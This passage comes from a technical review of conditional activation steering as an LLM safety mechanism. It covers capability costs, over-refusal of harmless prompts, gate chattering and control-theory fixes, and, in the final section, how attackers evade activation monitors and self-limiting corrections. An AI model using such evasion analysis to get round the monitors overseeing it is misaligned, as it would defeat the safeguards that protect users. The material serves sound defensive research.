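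CAST lowered Llama's score by 0.07 points on MMLU but by 26.3 points on the nearby harmless prompts, or about 130 extra refusals in 500. MMLU scores don't reflect this damage because few MMLU questions resemble a request for a weapon.

Suppose that 5% of a service's harmless requests were like the nearby prompts and the other 95% were like exam questions. The average costs on Llama would be

always-on steering: 0.05 × 49.3 + 0.95 × 6.2 ≈ 8.4 points

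CAST: 0.05 × 26.3 + 0.95 × 0.07 ≈ 1.4 points

CAST would still avoid most of the damage, but the remaining damage would be about 20 times what MMLU suggests. Almost all of it would affect people with legitimate questions about subjects such as weapons and computer security.

On Llama, most of the harmless prompts that CAST wrongly refused had the same structure as a harmful prompt, while on Gemma most shared words with one. Many over-refusal tests check only whether alarming words trigger refusals, so a developer who relies on them could miss the problem on Llama.

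AlphaSteer, which has no switch, was better than CAST at separating harmful requests from similar harmless ones. It refused more of the harmful prompts and answered more of the harmless ones on all four models. But on MMLU it lost more points than CAST on every model, and over 10 on two of them, so CAST's switch was better at leaving ordinary work alone. In tests by Herbster and colleagues, target projection, another self-limiting correction, lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 16 points.

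Canesse and colleagues found that AlphaSteer lowered MMLU scores, but Sheng and colleagues, who designed it, found that it slightly raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores on two mathematics tests, from 45% to 46% and from 81% to 84%. The two groups tested different abilities, and Canesse and colleagues trained their version on other data and chose the layers by a general rule. Steering methods seem to be sensitive to such choices, so a developer would have to measure how much capability the model loses with the version actually in use.

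Canesse and colleagues repeated the main test on Llama 4 Scout, a model with 109 billion parameters, where the switch preserved almost no extra helpfulness. Always-on steering raised the share of harmful prompts refused from 18.0% to 62.5%, and the model still answered 94.5% of nearby harmless prompts. With CAST, it refused 44.6% of harmful prompts, about 18 points fewer, and answered 94.6% of the harmless ones. The researchers didn't report MMLU scores for this model, so the switch may have preserved more capability on ordinary work.

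The scores depend on WildGuard, which classified each reply as a refusal or not. It agreed with the majority of three human readers on 92.6% of 202 replies. It more often missed a refusal than labeled a non-refusal as a refusal, so the true losses on harmless prompts may be slightly larger than the table shows.

### Estimating how often the gate fires

PatchBench doesn't report how often CAST's gate fired, but comparing CAST's losses with those of always-on steering allows an estimate. If each firing does the same average damage as always-on steering does to a prompt of that kind, then

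share of prompts on which the gate fires ≈ (loss with CAST) / (loss with always-on steering)

On Llama, the losses on nearby harmless prompts were 26.3 and 49.3 points, so the first was 53% of the second. For harmful prompts, the same calculation uses the gain in refusals instead of the loss.

| Estimated share on which the gate fires | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
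| MMLU questions | 17% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Nearby harmless prompts | 51% | 22% | 53% | 31% |
| Harmful prompts | 76% | 61% | 88% | 58% |

On these estimates, the gate fires on 1% to 17% of exam questions but on 22% to 53% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One likely reason is that the condition vector's training data contrasted harmful prompts with ordinary instructions, and a harmless question about silencers is more like the harmful prompts than like a request for a poem. The researchers also chose the threshold using validation prompts that included many harmful ones, so the gate probably fires more often than a real service would want.

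The assumption of equal damage could be wrong in either direction. The gate may fire mainly on prompts that the vector easily turns into refusals, in which case it fires less often than the table implies. But CAST steers only the layers after the one where it checks its condition, so each firing may have a weaker effect than always-on steering, and the gate may fire more often.

The estimates for nearby prompts are also rough. When Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write the neighbouring prompts instead of Mistral Large, the same calculation gives 23% to 82%. On Llama 4 Scout, it gives 98% for harmless prompts and 60% for harmful ones. Those figures are hard to believe for any gate trained to detect harm. Always-on steering lowered that model's score by only about four points on harmless prompts, so a few different replies would change the ratio greatly.

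### Whether better vectors would shrink the saving

If researchers found less damaging vectors, c would fall and the switch would save less. Measurements of c already vary widely. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports the largest changes in MMLU and in a trivia test for six models. Ten of the twelve figures are below five points, but one is 12.3. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), an automatic method for steering a model's internal features cut accuracy from 66% to 46% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 87% to 73% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

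How much capability a switch appears to save also depends on how capability is measured. In *GAPS*, CAST and DSAS both had lower perplexity than always-on steering at the same level of toxicity. But Qwen 3 1.7B scored about the same on MMLU with all the methods over most of the range, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would conclude that the gate saved no capability.

Steering can also cause harm that doesn't show up as lost capability. *SteeringSafety* compares 990 measurements of safety-related behaviours that steering was not meant to change. Of these, 515 got worse, 343 got better and 132 stayed the same. The harmful changes tended to be larger and made up 84% of the sum of squared changes.

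#### Steering within a capability budget

Raj measured how much steering can change a model's behaviour within a fixed loss of capability. The method first picks the layer where steering has the most effect on the behaviour. It then tries several strengths and keeps the most effective one that stays within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 points of lost capability. A strength qualifies only if the pessimistic end of its confidence interval is within budget on MMLU and on each of two tests of science and common sense. Raj calls the largest effects available at each budget a behaviour-capability frontier.

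Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering gave 56 cases. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions without adjusting them.

| Budget | Cases where some steering fitted the budget | Share of those that still worked and stayed within budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 76.8% |

Nearly all the settings still changed the model's behaviour at the 1-point budget, and most failures came from exceeding the budget. This is partly because a one-point loss is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions. Even so, a developer who wants a setting with c below one point can't rely on finding one.

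The settings chosen for a 3-point budget also lowered scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test that the budget didn't cover, by an average of 10.2 points. With only 64 questions per setting, the drop was clear in 14 of the 56 cases. In the opening example, a 3-point loss would put the break-even point at 593 failures per harmful reply, while a 10.2-point loss would put it above 2,000, so a developer who relied on the budget would greatly underestimate how much capability a switch could save.

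The gentler settings may also be too weak for a safety mechanism. In free-form replies, steering towards refusal at the 3-point budget gave an average refusal score of 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4, slightly below the 2.62 measured without steering.

#### Choosing a less damaging change

Instead of limiting the strength, a developer can look for a change that has the same intended effect and disturbs less. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change along all the directions that steering isn't meant to affect. Nobody has a complete list of these directions, so they use a sample of ordinary activations in their place. If r is an ordinary activation, then

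collateral damage = average of (r · (h′ − h))²

Suppose the ordinary activations are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and we want to raise the sum of an activation's two numbers by 1. Adding (0.5, 0.5) does this with collateral damage of (2² + 1²)/2 = 2.5. Adding (0.1, 0.9) also does it, but the damage is only (1.2² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.9, because it barely changes the first number, which the model uses more heavily.

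The COAST method searches for the change that does the least damage while keeping the activation's length fixed. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the damage measure closely tracked lost accuracy on six short benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. In tests of steering models to comply with harmful requests, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than adding a vector did at the same success rate.

Most of that gain probably came from keeping the length fixed. Slerp, a simpler method that rotates the activation towards the target without changing its length, came within 0.33 points of COAST's average accuracy on all four models. COAST also slowed generation by up to 4%, so it offers little over Slerp in these tests, but much of the damage from plain addition seems avoidable with either method.

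In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Methods that learn their vectors by training usually had better trade-offs than those that take an average difference. The table shows results for three methods on the smaller model, which had to work a given concept into its replies. A language model graded each quality from 0 to 2.

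| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR (learned) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Written instruction, no steering | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A-PSR had four times the effect of the simple vector with less than twice the loss of relevance. This result doesn't show that selective steering is unnecessary, because A-PSR already adjusts its strength to each token's activation. On either model, any steering method with a stronger effect than the written instruction also had more side effects overall. A developer might therefore compare a switch with a permanent instruction in the prompt as well as with always-on steering. However, none of the concepts was a safety behaviour, and a model whose safety training fails under attack may also fail to follow an instruction.

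Side effects also grew when Yang and colleagues used prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The loss of relevance caused by the simple vector rose from 0.27 to 0.61, while the vector's effect on the concept hardly changed. A developer who measured c only in English would underestimate it for users of other languages.

### Steering compressed models

Many developers run quantized open models, which store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. If quantization made steering more damaging, a switch would save more capability in these models. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They steered each version of a model until the sentiment of its text shifted by the same amount, then compared how much the GSM8K scores fell.

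At full precision, steering lowered capability scores by 2 to 5 points. With 8-bit weights the drop was 1 point smaller, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 points larger, so any difference is probably small. The 4-bit result was inconclusive, with an interval from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 points larger. Bhandari and Wade removed refusal from their plan, so how much refusal steering lowers the scores of compressed models is still unknown.

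Compression did far more damage to Mistral 7B than steering did. Storing the model in 4 bits lowered its GSM8K score from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering. A developer who compared the steered 4-bit model with the original would wrongly blame steering for this loss and overestimate how much capability a switch could recover.

The experiment also showed that MMLU can underestimate how much steering reduces capability. When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token of the text, MMLU scores stayed flat at every steering strength. The model answers a multiple-choice question in one step, so steering acted only once, whereas in a long answer it acts again at each new token. When they steered all the tokens of the question, the score fell from 80% to 36%. A flat MMLU score may therefore mean that the test barely applied the steering.

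In experiments that steered the length of a model's reasoning, the effect had a sudden limit. Replies became at most 12% to 30% shorter, depending on the model, and slightly stronger steering made them empty. Compression didn't change this pattern. A gate makes strong steering more attractive because it would affect few harmless requests, but a developer who raises the strength for that reason could cross such a limit on the requests where the fallback has to work.

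### When refusal is both the aim and the cost

Better vectors reduce accidental damage, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems. But a refusal vector also does damage when it works as intended, because refusing a harmless request is a failure. A more effective refusal vector therefore makes a switch more valuable. A perfect one would make the model refuse everything, so c would be 100 points, and the break-even point in the opening example would rise from 989 failures to almost 20,000.

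Honesty is different because users rarely want less of it. If a vector made a model more honest and changed nothing else, leaving it on would do no harm, and a switch would only add cases where steering failed to turn on when needed. The reward hacking experiments are close to this case, since always-on steering stopped the cheating with no clear loss of programming ability.

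## Whether switching makes the output unstable

A gate that checks every token can respond to problems that appear partway through a reply, but it creates a feedback loop. Steering changes what the model writes, and the monitor then reads activations computed from that text. If steering lowers the risk score, the gate may turn steering off, which lets the score rise until the gate turns steering on again.

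Control engineers have long dealt with loops like this. Their theory predicts several problems for steering gates, but researchers have tested only a few of these predictions in language models.

### How steering changes the monitor's next reading

Steering at one token can affect later tokens through the text the model generates. It changes the probabilities for the next token, so the model may output a different token, and every later activation depends on that token.

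Steering can also affect later tokens through the attention cache. At each layer, the model computes vectors called keys and values for every token, which later tokens use to retrieve information about it. The model stores these vectors to avoid recomputing them. If steering changes an activation at layer 16, the keys and values in the layers above change too, and the changed vectors stay in the cache after steering stops.

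If a monitor reads layer 16 just before the push, or any earlier layer, steering can change its score only by changing the text. A monitor that reads a later layer also picks up the push itself, so its score could fall even if the text is no safer. *FaithSteer-BENCH* found cases in which activations moved as intended but behaviour stayed the same. In such cases, a monitor on a later layer might turn steering off too soon.

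### Chattering in a toy loop

Chattering is rapid switching on and off around a threshold. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes it in safety filters for machines. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can turn the safety constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the controls jerky and wears out moving parts. *Eureka* (2026), which presents a system that switches between two ways of organizing AI agents, warns that small estimation errors can also cause chattering if the system uses the same threshold to switch in both directions.

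Chattering can happen without any noise. Suppose a risk score r changes at each token as follows:

without steering: next r = 0.5r + 0.5

with steering: next r = 0.5r + 0.5 − 0.6

Without steering, r settles at 1. With constant steering, it settles at −0.2. If r starts at 1 and the gate steers whenever r is above 0.5, the first seven tokens are:

| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
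| r | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Steering | on | off | on | off | on | off | on |

The switch soon alternates between on and off at every token, with r moving between about 0.2 and 0.6. It can't stay in either state because r rises toward a value above the threshold when steering is off and falls toward a value below it when steering is on.

### Hysteresis, dwell time and latches

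Hysteresis slows the switching by using a higher threshold to switch on than to switch off. *One-way pressure-independent valves with hysteresis and chattering* (2026), a mathematical study of gas valves, describes such a switch, which can't switch back until its input reaches the other threshold. In the toy loop, switching on above 0.5 and off below 0 gives a cycle of five tokens, three with steering and two without. Hysteresis doesn't always remove switching in real systems either. In the valve simulations, the upper threshold broke up the regular cycle, but the valve still switched sporadically.

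A minimum dwell time is the shortest time a system must stay in one state before it can switch again. Jäger and colleagues explain that engineers use it to let the disturbance from one switch die away before the next. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that hysteresis guarantees a minimum dwell time when the score varies smoothly. For example, if the thresholds are 0.5 apart and the score can change by at most 0.1 per token, at least five tokens must pass between switches. But a single word can change the meaning of a text, so a probe's score may jump. In the toy loop with hysteresis, r rises by 0.54 in one token, which reduces the guarantee to a single token. To guarantee a longer dwell time, a developer would have to count the tokens between switches.

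A latch stays on once triggered. With a latch, the toy loop settles at −0.2 and never chatters. Hysteresis becomes a latch if its lower threshold is too low to reach, which in this loop means −0.2 or below.

| Rule | Length of cycle | Tokens steered | Range of r in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, at 0.5 | 2 tokens | 50% | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| On above 0.5, off below 0 | 5 tokens | 60% | −0.08 to 0.73 |
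| One threshold, at least 4 tokens on and 4 off | 8 tokens | 50% | −0.13 to 0.93 |
| One threshold, at least 4 tokens on | 6 tokens | 67% | −0.14 to 0.71 |
| Latch | no cycle | 100% | settles at −0.20 |

Slower switching allows larger swings in risk. The rule with a minimum time off allows the largest swings, because the gate must stay off while the risk r climbs to 0.93. A safety gate should therefore have a minimum time on but be able to switch on at any moment.

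A latch avoids these swings, but after a false alarm it keeps steering until the reply ends. If a monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token and its errors were independent, a gate without memory would steer 0.1% of the tokens in harmless 500-token replies, while a latch would steer about 21%. Simplex systems avoid this problem by handing control back once the machine has recovered.

In CAST, Lee and colleagues check only the prompt and then steer the whole reply if the condition holds. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reran CAST as a baseline using the official code, confirms that CAST checks nothing after the prompt. Steering therefore can't switch on and off during a reply, and a longer reply doesn't give CAST more chances to trigger steering by mistake. This suits refusals, since a refusal that turned into compliance halfway would be useless. *GAPS* instead runs CAST's check at every generated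 token, so steering can switch on and off within a reply.

A graded response can avoid chattering because it has no jump. If the push in the toy loop were 0.6r at every token, r would settle at 0.45. DSAS works in a similar way, mixing steered and unsteered activations. Control engineers call this blending, and Jäger and colleagues warn that two blended controllers can settle in a state nobody intended or cancel each other out. The toy loop would stay permanently between steered and unsteered, at 45% strength, with the risk just below the switch's threshold. A graded response can also be too steep. With a push of 1.6r, each swing would be 10% larger than the one before.

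### How CLABS decides which tokens to steer

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, analysed this kind of loop for a steering gate. They limited each gate to a set share of tokens, such as half, and compared which tokens the gates steered.

Their simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far the current activation lies along the desired direction and steers the token if this value, the alignment, is below a threshold. Like the switch that chatters in the toy loop, CFP has no memory.

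Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a memory and an element of chance. At each token, it goes through these steps:

1. Measure the alignment, in standard deviations above or below its usual value.
2. Subtract it from a target to get the error, e.
3. Update a running average of the error, ē, by taking 80% of the old average and 20% of the new error.
4. Calculate the steering probability, p = p₀ + κₚe + κᵢē, and limit it to between 0 and 1.
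5. Steer the token with probability p.

The constant p₀ sets the budget, and κₚ and κᵢ set how strongly the gate responds to the current error and to the average error. The tests used κₚ = 1, κᵢ = 0.2 and a target alignment of 0.75, so an alignment of 0.55 gives an error of 0.2. If the previous average error was 0.3 and p₀ is 0.2, the new average is 0.28 and the steering probability is 0.2 + (1 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.28), or about 46%.

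The memory lets CLABS use more of its budget on sustained drift than on brief dips, but the difference is modest with these settings. An error that stays at e eventually adds 1.2e to the probability, while one that alternates between e and −e adds about 1.02e at its peaks.

### What the stability theorem covers

To show that CLABS is stable, Eshraghi and colleagues assume a linear response to steering:

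next alignment = φ × alignment + (1 − φ) × b + g × m + noise

Here φ is the share of the alignment that carries over to the next token, b is the level at which alignment settles without steering, g is the effect of steering one token, and m is 1 if CLABS steers the token and 0 if it doesn't. The toy loop has the same form but tracks risk instead of alignment, with φ = 0.5 and g = 0.6.

Let β (beta) be the weight of the newest error in the running average, which is 0.2 in the tests. The theorem applies if

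0 ≤ φ − gκₚ < 1 and gκᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκₚ)/β

The expected error then settles at a fixed value, and the random variation around it stays bounded. With the settings in the tests, the second condition holds whenever the first does, and the first reduces to g ≤ φ. This means that steering one token must not raise the next token's alignment by more than φ standard deviations, where φ is always less than one. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The toy loop narrowly fails it but would still be stable with these settings.

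Eshraghi and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns the linear model and gives no worst-case guarantee for real text. They don't estimate φ or g for the language models they tested, so the condition remains unchecked. The linear assumption is also doubtful here. CLABS reads the activation just before steering it at the same layer, so steering one token can affect the next reading only by changing the word the model picks. Some pushes will change the word and others won't, so a constant effect g describes them poorly.

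The theorem also assumes that the steering probability never reaches 0 or 1. But with κₚ = 1, a change of one standard deviation in the alignment moves the probability across its whole range. If the alignment were normally distributed with its usual standard deviation, the probability would be strictly between 0 and 1 for at most 38% of tokens, even without the memory term. The assumption probably fails on most of the remaining tokens.

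Even where the theorem holds, the error usually settles at a nonzero value, because the running average gives older values less and less weight. The theorem also doesn't rule out frequent switching. At a steering probability of 50%, CLABS switches steering on or off at half of all tokens on average.

### Tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B

Eshraghi and colleagues tested the gates on two base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They steered at layer 16, either to reduce toxicity or to make the text express fear or sadness. All the gates used the same vector at the same strength. The table shows perplexity on 200 general instructions while steering to reduce toxicity. The random gate steers each token with a fixed probability.

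| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B: random / CFP / CLABS | Llama 3.1 8B: random / CFP / CLABS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 20% | 25.6 / 23.1 / 22.8 | 23.6 / 21.6 / 21.3 |
| 50% | 30.2 / 24.5 / 23.9 | 27.8 / 22.8 / 22.3 |
| 80% | 39.9 / 27.8 / 26.5 | 35.8 / 25.7 / 24.6 |
| All | 41.2 | 36.9 |

On Gemma, steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, while steering half of them with CLABS raised it only to 23.9. Steering 80% of the tokens with CLABS added 3.5 points, and steering the remaining 20% added almost 15 more. CLABS tends to leave out tokens that are already well aligned, so steering seems to damage those tokens most.

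The random gate provides the best evidence on whether frequent switching does harm. When it steers 50% of tokens, it turns steering on or off every two tokens on average. This raised Gemma's perplexity by 7.2 points, less than half of the 18.2 points that full steering added. If switching itself were harmful, the increase should have been more than half. When the gate steered 80% of tokens, the increase was slightly more than 80% of full steering's, but the results vary too much between runs to show that switching was the cause.

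Memory doesn't seem to be essential for fluent text, since the difference in perplexity between CFP and CLABS was small compared with the variation between runs. Memory may make steering somewhat more effective. In a separate test on Gemma with half the tokens steered, CLABS reduced the toxicity score by 0.24 with its memory term and by 0.21 without it (standard deviation 0.02 for both). On the emotion targets, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of full steering while steering about half the tokens.

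The tests also provide some evidence of a feedback loop. The researchers had to set each gate's threshold while steering was running, because a threshold set on unsteered text would have steered too few tokens. They measured the share of tokens steered, but not how often steering switched on and off or whether alignment rose and fell in cycles. Chattering therefore remains a prediction for language models, and these results suggest it may do little damage to fluency.

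The results may not carry over to refusal, because a refusal is a decision about the whole reply, while toxicity and emotion can vary from word to word. A model that switched between refusing and complying could write fluent sentences and still reveal dangerous information.

### PID steering and overshoot

Many industrial controllers adjust their strength using three terms. The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the sum of past errors, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) applied this method, known as PID control, to steering. Their loop runs from layer to layer instead of from token to token. If r(k) is the average difference between wanted and unwanted activations at layer k, the steering vector there is

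u(k) = Kₚ r(k) + Kᵢ × (sum of r over earlier layers) + K_d × (r(k) − r(k − 1))

Suppose the differences in three successive layers are 4, 3 and 1, and the constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The vector at the third layer is then 1 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.6.

The proportional term alone leaves a lasting error, as the graded push in the toy loop did when it settled at 0.45. An integral term can remove that error but may cause overshoot, where the correction goes past the target. For example, if the push in the toy loop were 0.4 times the sum of all risk scores so far, r would go from 1 to 0.6, 0.16, −0.12 and −0.22 before returning towards 0. In a safety system, overshoot could cause a period of needless refusals. The derivative term counteracts overshoot by weakening the push when the error is already falling.

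Nguyen and colleagues proved that, in their model of the layers, adding the derivative term never makes the first overshoot larger. In measurements on Qwen 2.5 3B, proportional control left a lasting error, as expected, while adding the integral term caused a large overshoot and adding the derivative term as well made the overshoot smaller. With a high integral term and a low proportional term, results became erratic, but a small derivative term restored steady improvement.

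On Gemma 2 2B, PID steering reduced toxicity from 4.17% to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for the corresponding proportional method. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced toxicity from 5.80% to 0.72%, compared with 1.21% for the proportional method. These gains over the proportional method are about as large as the variation between runs.

PID steering computes its vectors in advance and adds them at every token, so its analysis doesn't show whether a gate would switch rapidly on and off during a reply. The analysis is more relevant to methods that steer many layers at once, where each layer receives the results of corrections made in earlier layers.

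The closest test of a feedback controller running over time comes from robotics. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered a model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. They note that steering at a fixed strength often causes overcorrection and oscillation. The unsteered robot completed 71.37% of its tasks. Strong fixed steering cut this to as little as 1.8%, while a PID feedback controller kept it close to the original level. Some of this advantage may have come from weaker steering, because the researchers capped the controller's strength. The controller could also measure the arm's height directly, whereas a gate for text has only a monitor's estimate of risk, so the monitor's errors would affect the steering.

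### What remains after steering stops

Turning steering off stops the direct changes to the model's activations, but the steered text stays in the conversation and the altered keys and values stay in the cache. A developer could clear the cache and have the model process the text again without steering, but this wouldn't change the text itself.

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, tested whether two steered behaviours persisted after steering stopped. One intervention made Llama 3.1 8B multiply numbers instead of adding them, and the other made Qwen3 4B answer in Chinese instead of English. Multiplication persisted in 8% to 33% of cases, and answering in Chinese persisted in 83% to 100%.

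Liu then gave the unsteered Qwen model an opening written in Chinese, and it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none when it started from its normal opening. The cache contained no steered states, so the text alone was enough to keep the model writing in Chinese.

Whether a gate would switch on and off repeatedly depends partly on whether the steered behaviour continues after steering stops. In the toy loop, risk starts to return as soon as steering stops. If the steered text instead made the rest of the reply safer, as the Chinese text kept the model writing in Chinese, the gate might fire once and then stay off. A behaviour that reverts, like the multiplication, would keep triggering the gate. Refusal might continue once the model has clearly begun to refuse, but a developer would have to test this for each model and type of request.

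### Going back to rewrite the text

Text also causes trouble when steering starts late, because the model continues from whatever it wrote before the alarm. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, deal with this by deleting the last few tokens. Their method, FASB, works as follows:

1. After each token, probes on selected parts of the model estimate the probability that the reply has gone wrong.
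2. If the probability is above a threshold, FASB deletes the last ten tokens.
3. The model writes them again with steering, at a strength proportional to that probability.
4. Steering stays on for the rest of the reply, so FASB is a latch.

The researchers tested it on Llama 2 7B Chat with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

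| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Always-on steering at a fixed strength | 76.1 |
| FASB, deciding from the question alone | 72.6 |
| FASB without backtracking | 62.1 |
| FASB | 80.6 |
| FASB at a fixed strength | 82.1 |

Without backtracking, steering after an alarm was worse than not steering. The falsehood was probably already in the text by then, and steering made the rest of the answer less informative. With backtracking, the share of truthful answers rose from 66.8% to 93.9%, but the share of informative ones fell from 99.5% to 85.8%. These results come from one older model and concern truthfulness, so they don't show how well backtracking would work for refusals.

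A chatbot that backtracks has to hold back its last ten tokens, or the user will see text that it later replaces. At the speed Herbster and colleagues measured on Llama 3.3 70B, this would delay the reply by about 0.6 seconds. Ten tokens may also be too few, since Alfano and colleagues' cybersecurity monitor sometimes fired only after the first harmful step. Deleting the text doesn't undo a harmful command that an agent has already run.

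## What changes when someone tries to evade the monitor

Most error rates so far come from fixed test sets. A user who wants dangerous help can look for requests that the monitor misses and send only those. This weakens a switch more than it weakens always-on steering, because one missed detection leaves the model unsteered.

### Faults and adversaries

Engineers usually design runtime assurance to handle faults and disturbances of limited size. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes fault tolerance as the core idea of Simplex. The safety proof relies on a model of the machine, with limits on how far wind or sensor errors can push it from its predicted path. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model. Unlike wind, an attacker deliberately searches for cases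 the engineers left out.

Simplex does protect against one kind of attack, because its proof holds even if the complex controller is malicious. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) used this to defend industrial plants against malware. They put the backup and the decision logic on separate, trusted hardware. They also monitored how long the control program took to run, since malicious code would change its timing. They could detect changes as small as 0.6 microseconds.

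The design still needs accurate readings. The Stuxnet worm, which prompted the work, drove motors outside their safe speeds while operators saw normal values. Conditional steering has a similar weakness because the monitor reads activations that the model computes from the user's text, which gives an attacker some control over those readings.

Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts designing a system to withstand an adversary with programming "Murphy's" computer, where things go wrong by chance. It describes flaws in two security protocols, each only a few messages long, that experts took 12 and 17 years to find. A monitor that has passed its tests may also have flaws that nobody has found yet.

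### Average and worst-case detection

A detection rate is an average over the attacks in a test, so it depends on how common each kind is. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of one kind of attack and 20% of another. If 95% of attacks are of the first kind, the overall rate is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 95%

If attackers all change to the other kind, the rate falls to 20%, although the monitor is exactly the same.

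Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend measuring intrusion detectors separately for each kind of attack, because attackers decide how often each kind occurs. They also note that once someone finds a hole, intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it. Separate measurements would reveal large differences like those Google's researchers found between short, long and multi-turn attacks, but only for the kinds of attack the developer thought to test. In Zheng and colleagues' design, the known failures and the monitor's thresholds come from testing, so an attack unlike any in the tests may fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

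Some control systems have a detector with a worst-case guarantee. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe one for self-driving cars that finds obstacles with a laser scanner. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the detector would find every obstacle at least half a metre tall at a distance of 30 metres. Engineers can use this to calculate a safe maximum speed. Harmful requests have no obvious equivalent of height, so a developer knows roughly how many requests a monitor misses in a test but can't say in advance which ones it is certain to catch.

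Researchers have evaded activation monitors in experiments. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports tests in which a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 blocked none of the adversarial prompts.

### How evasion changes the harm

Let e be the share of risky requests that evade the monitor. As before, u and s are the shares of risky requests that get a harmful reply without and with steering. The requests that evade the monitor get the unsteered model and the rest get the steered one, so with a switch

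share of risky requests that get a harmful reply = e × u + (1 − e) × s

The table uses the earlier rates of 60% without steering and 10% with it. The last column gives the chance that an attacker who tries ten times gets at least one harmful reply, assuming the attempts are independent.

| System | Harmful replies, one attempt | At least one in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on steering | 10% | 65% |
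| Switch, e = 0.05 | 12.5% | 74% |
| Switch, e = 0.8 | 50% | 99.9% |
| No steering | 60% | 99.99% |

With the usual mix of attacks in the example above, e is about 0.05 and the switch is nearly as safe as always-on steering. When attackers concentrate on the monitor's weak spot, e rises to 0.8 and the switch allows five times as much harm. Always-on steering has no monitor to evade, so it stays at 10% in this model, which is still a poor defence against someone who can keep trying.

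Evasion also changes the trade-off with capability. In the earlier example, the monitor missed 10% of risky requests, and the switch was the better choice if one harmful reply was less bad than 989 failures on harmless requests. With e at 0.8, the break-even point falls to 124 failures. If news of the weakness also attracted ten times as many risky requests, the break-even point would fall to about 12. A developer might still prefer a switch to prevent rude replies, but would have much less reason to rely on one to prevent help with weapons.

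### Attacks on the other designs

The calculation assumes that steering works equally well on every risky request. An attacker can also search for requests on which it fails. If that search raised s from 10% to 40%, always-on steering would allow harmful replies to 40% of risky requests, and a switch with e = 0.8 would allow 56%. The gap between them is

e × (u − s)

so it shrinks from 40 points to 16. Always-on steering is safer than the switch as long as steering still helps, but its 10% harm rate is no more of a worst-case guarantee than the monitor's detection rate.

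Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests offer some indirect evidence that a safeguard may not withstand attack just because it is always on. On Vicuna 7B, an older open model, attacks succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards, and a safety instruction that was always in the prompt made no clear difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test always-on steering, which might have held up better.

Disguising a harmful request can also weaken a self-limiting correction or turn it off. If the correction pushes activations up to a cap of 2, a harmful request at −1 gets a push of 3. A disguise that moved the activation to 1.5 would reduce the push to 0.5, and one that moved it to 2 or above would eliminate the push. Attacks that adapt to such a correction can succeed, and one often succeeded against BarrierSteer.

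Corrections and gates that check every token may be harder to evade than a gate that checks only the prompt, because an attacker has to keep the activations looking safe while the model writes the harmful part of the reply. How much harder depends on whether the model can produce that text while its activations score as safe.

### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several safeguards at once. The US nuclear regulator warned in draft guidance on digital control systems (NRC, 2015) that a software error could defeat hardware redundancy. For example, three computers running the same faulty program can all fail on the same input.

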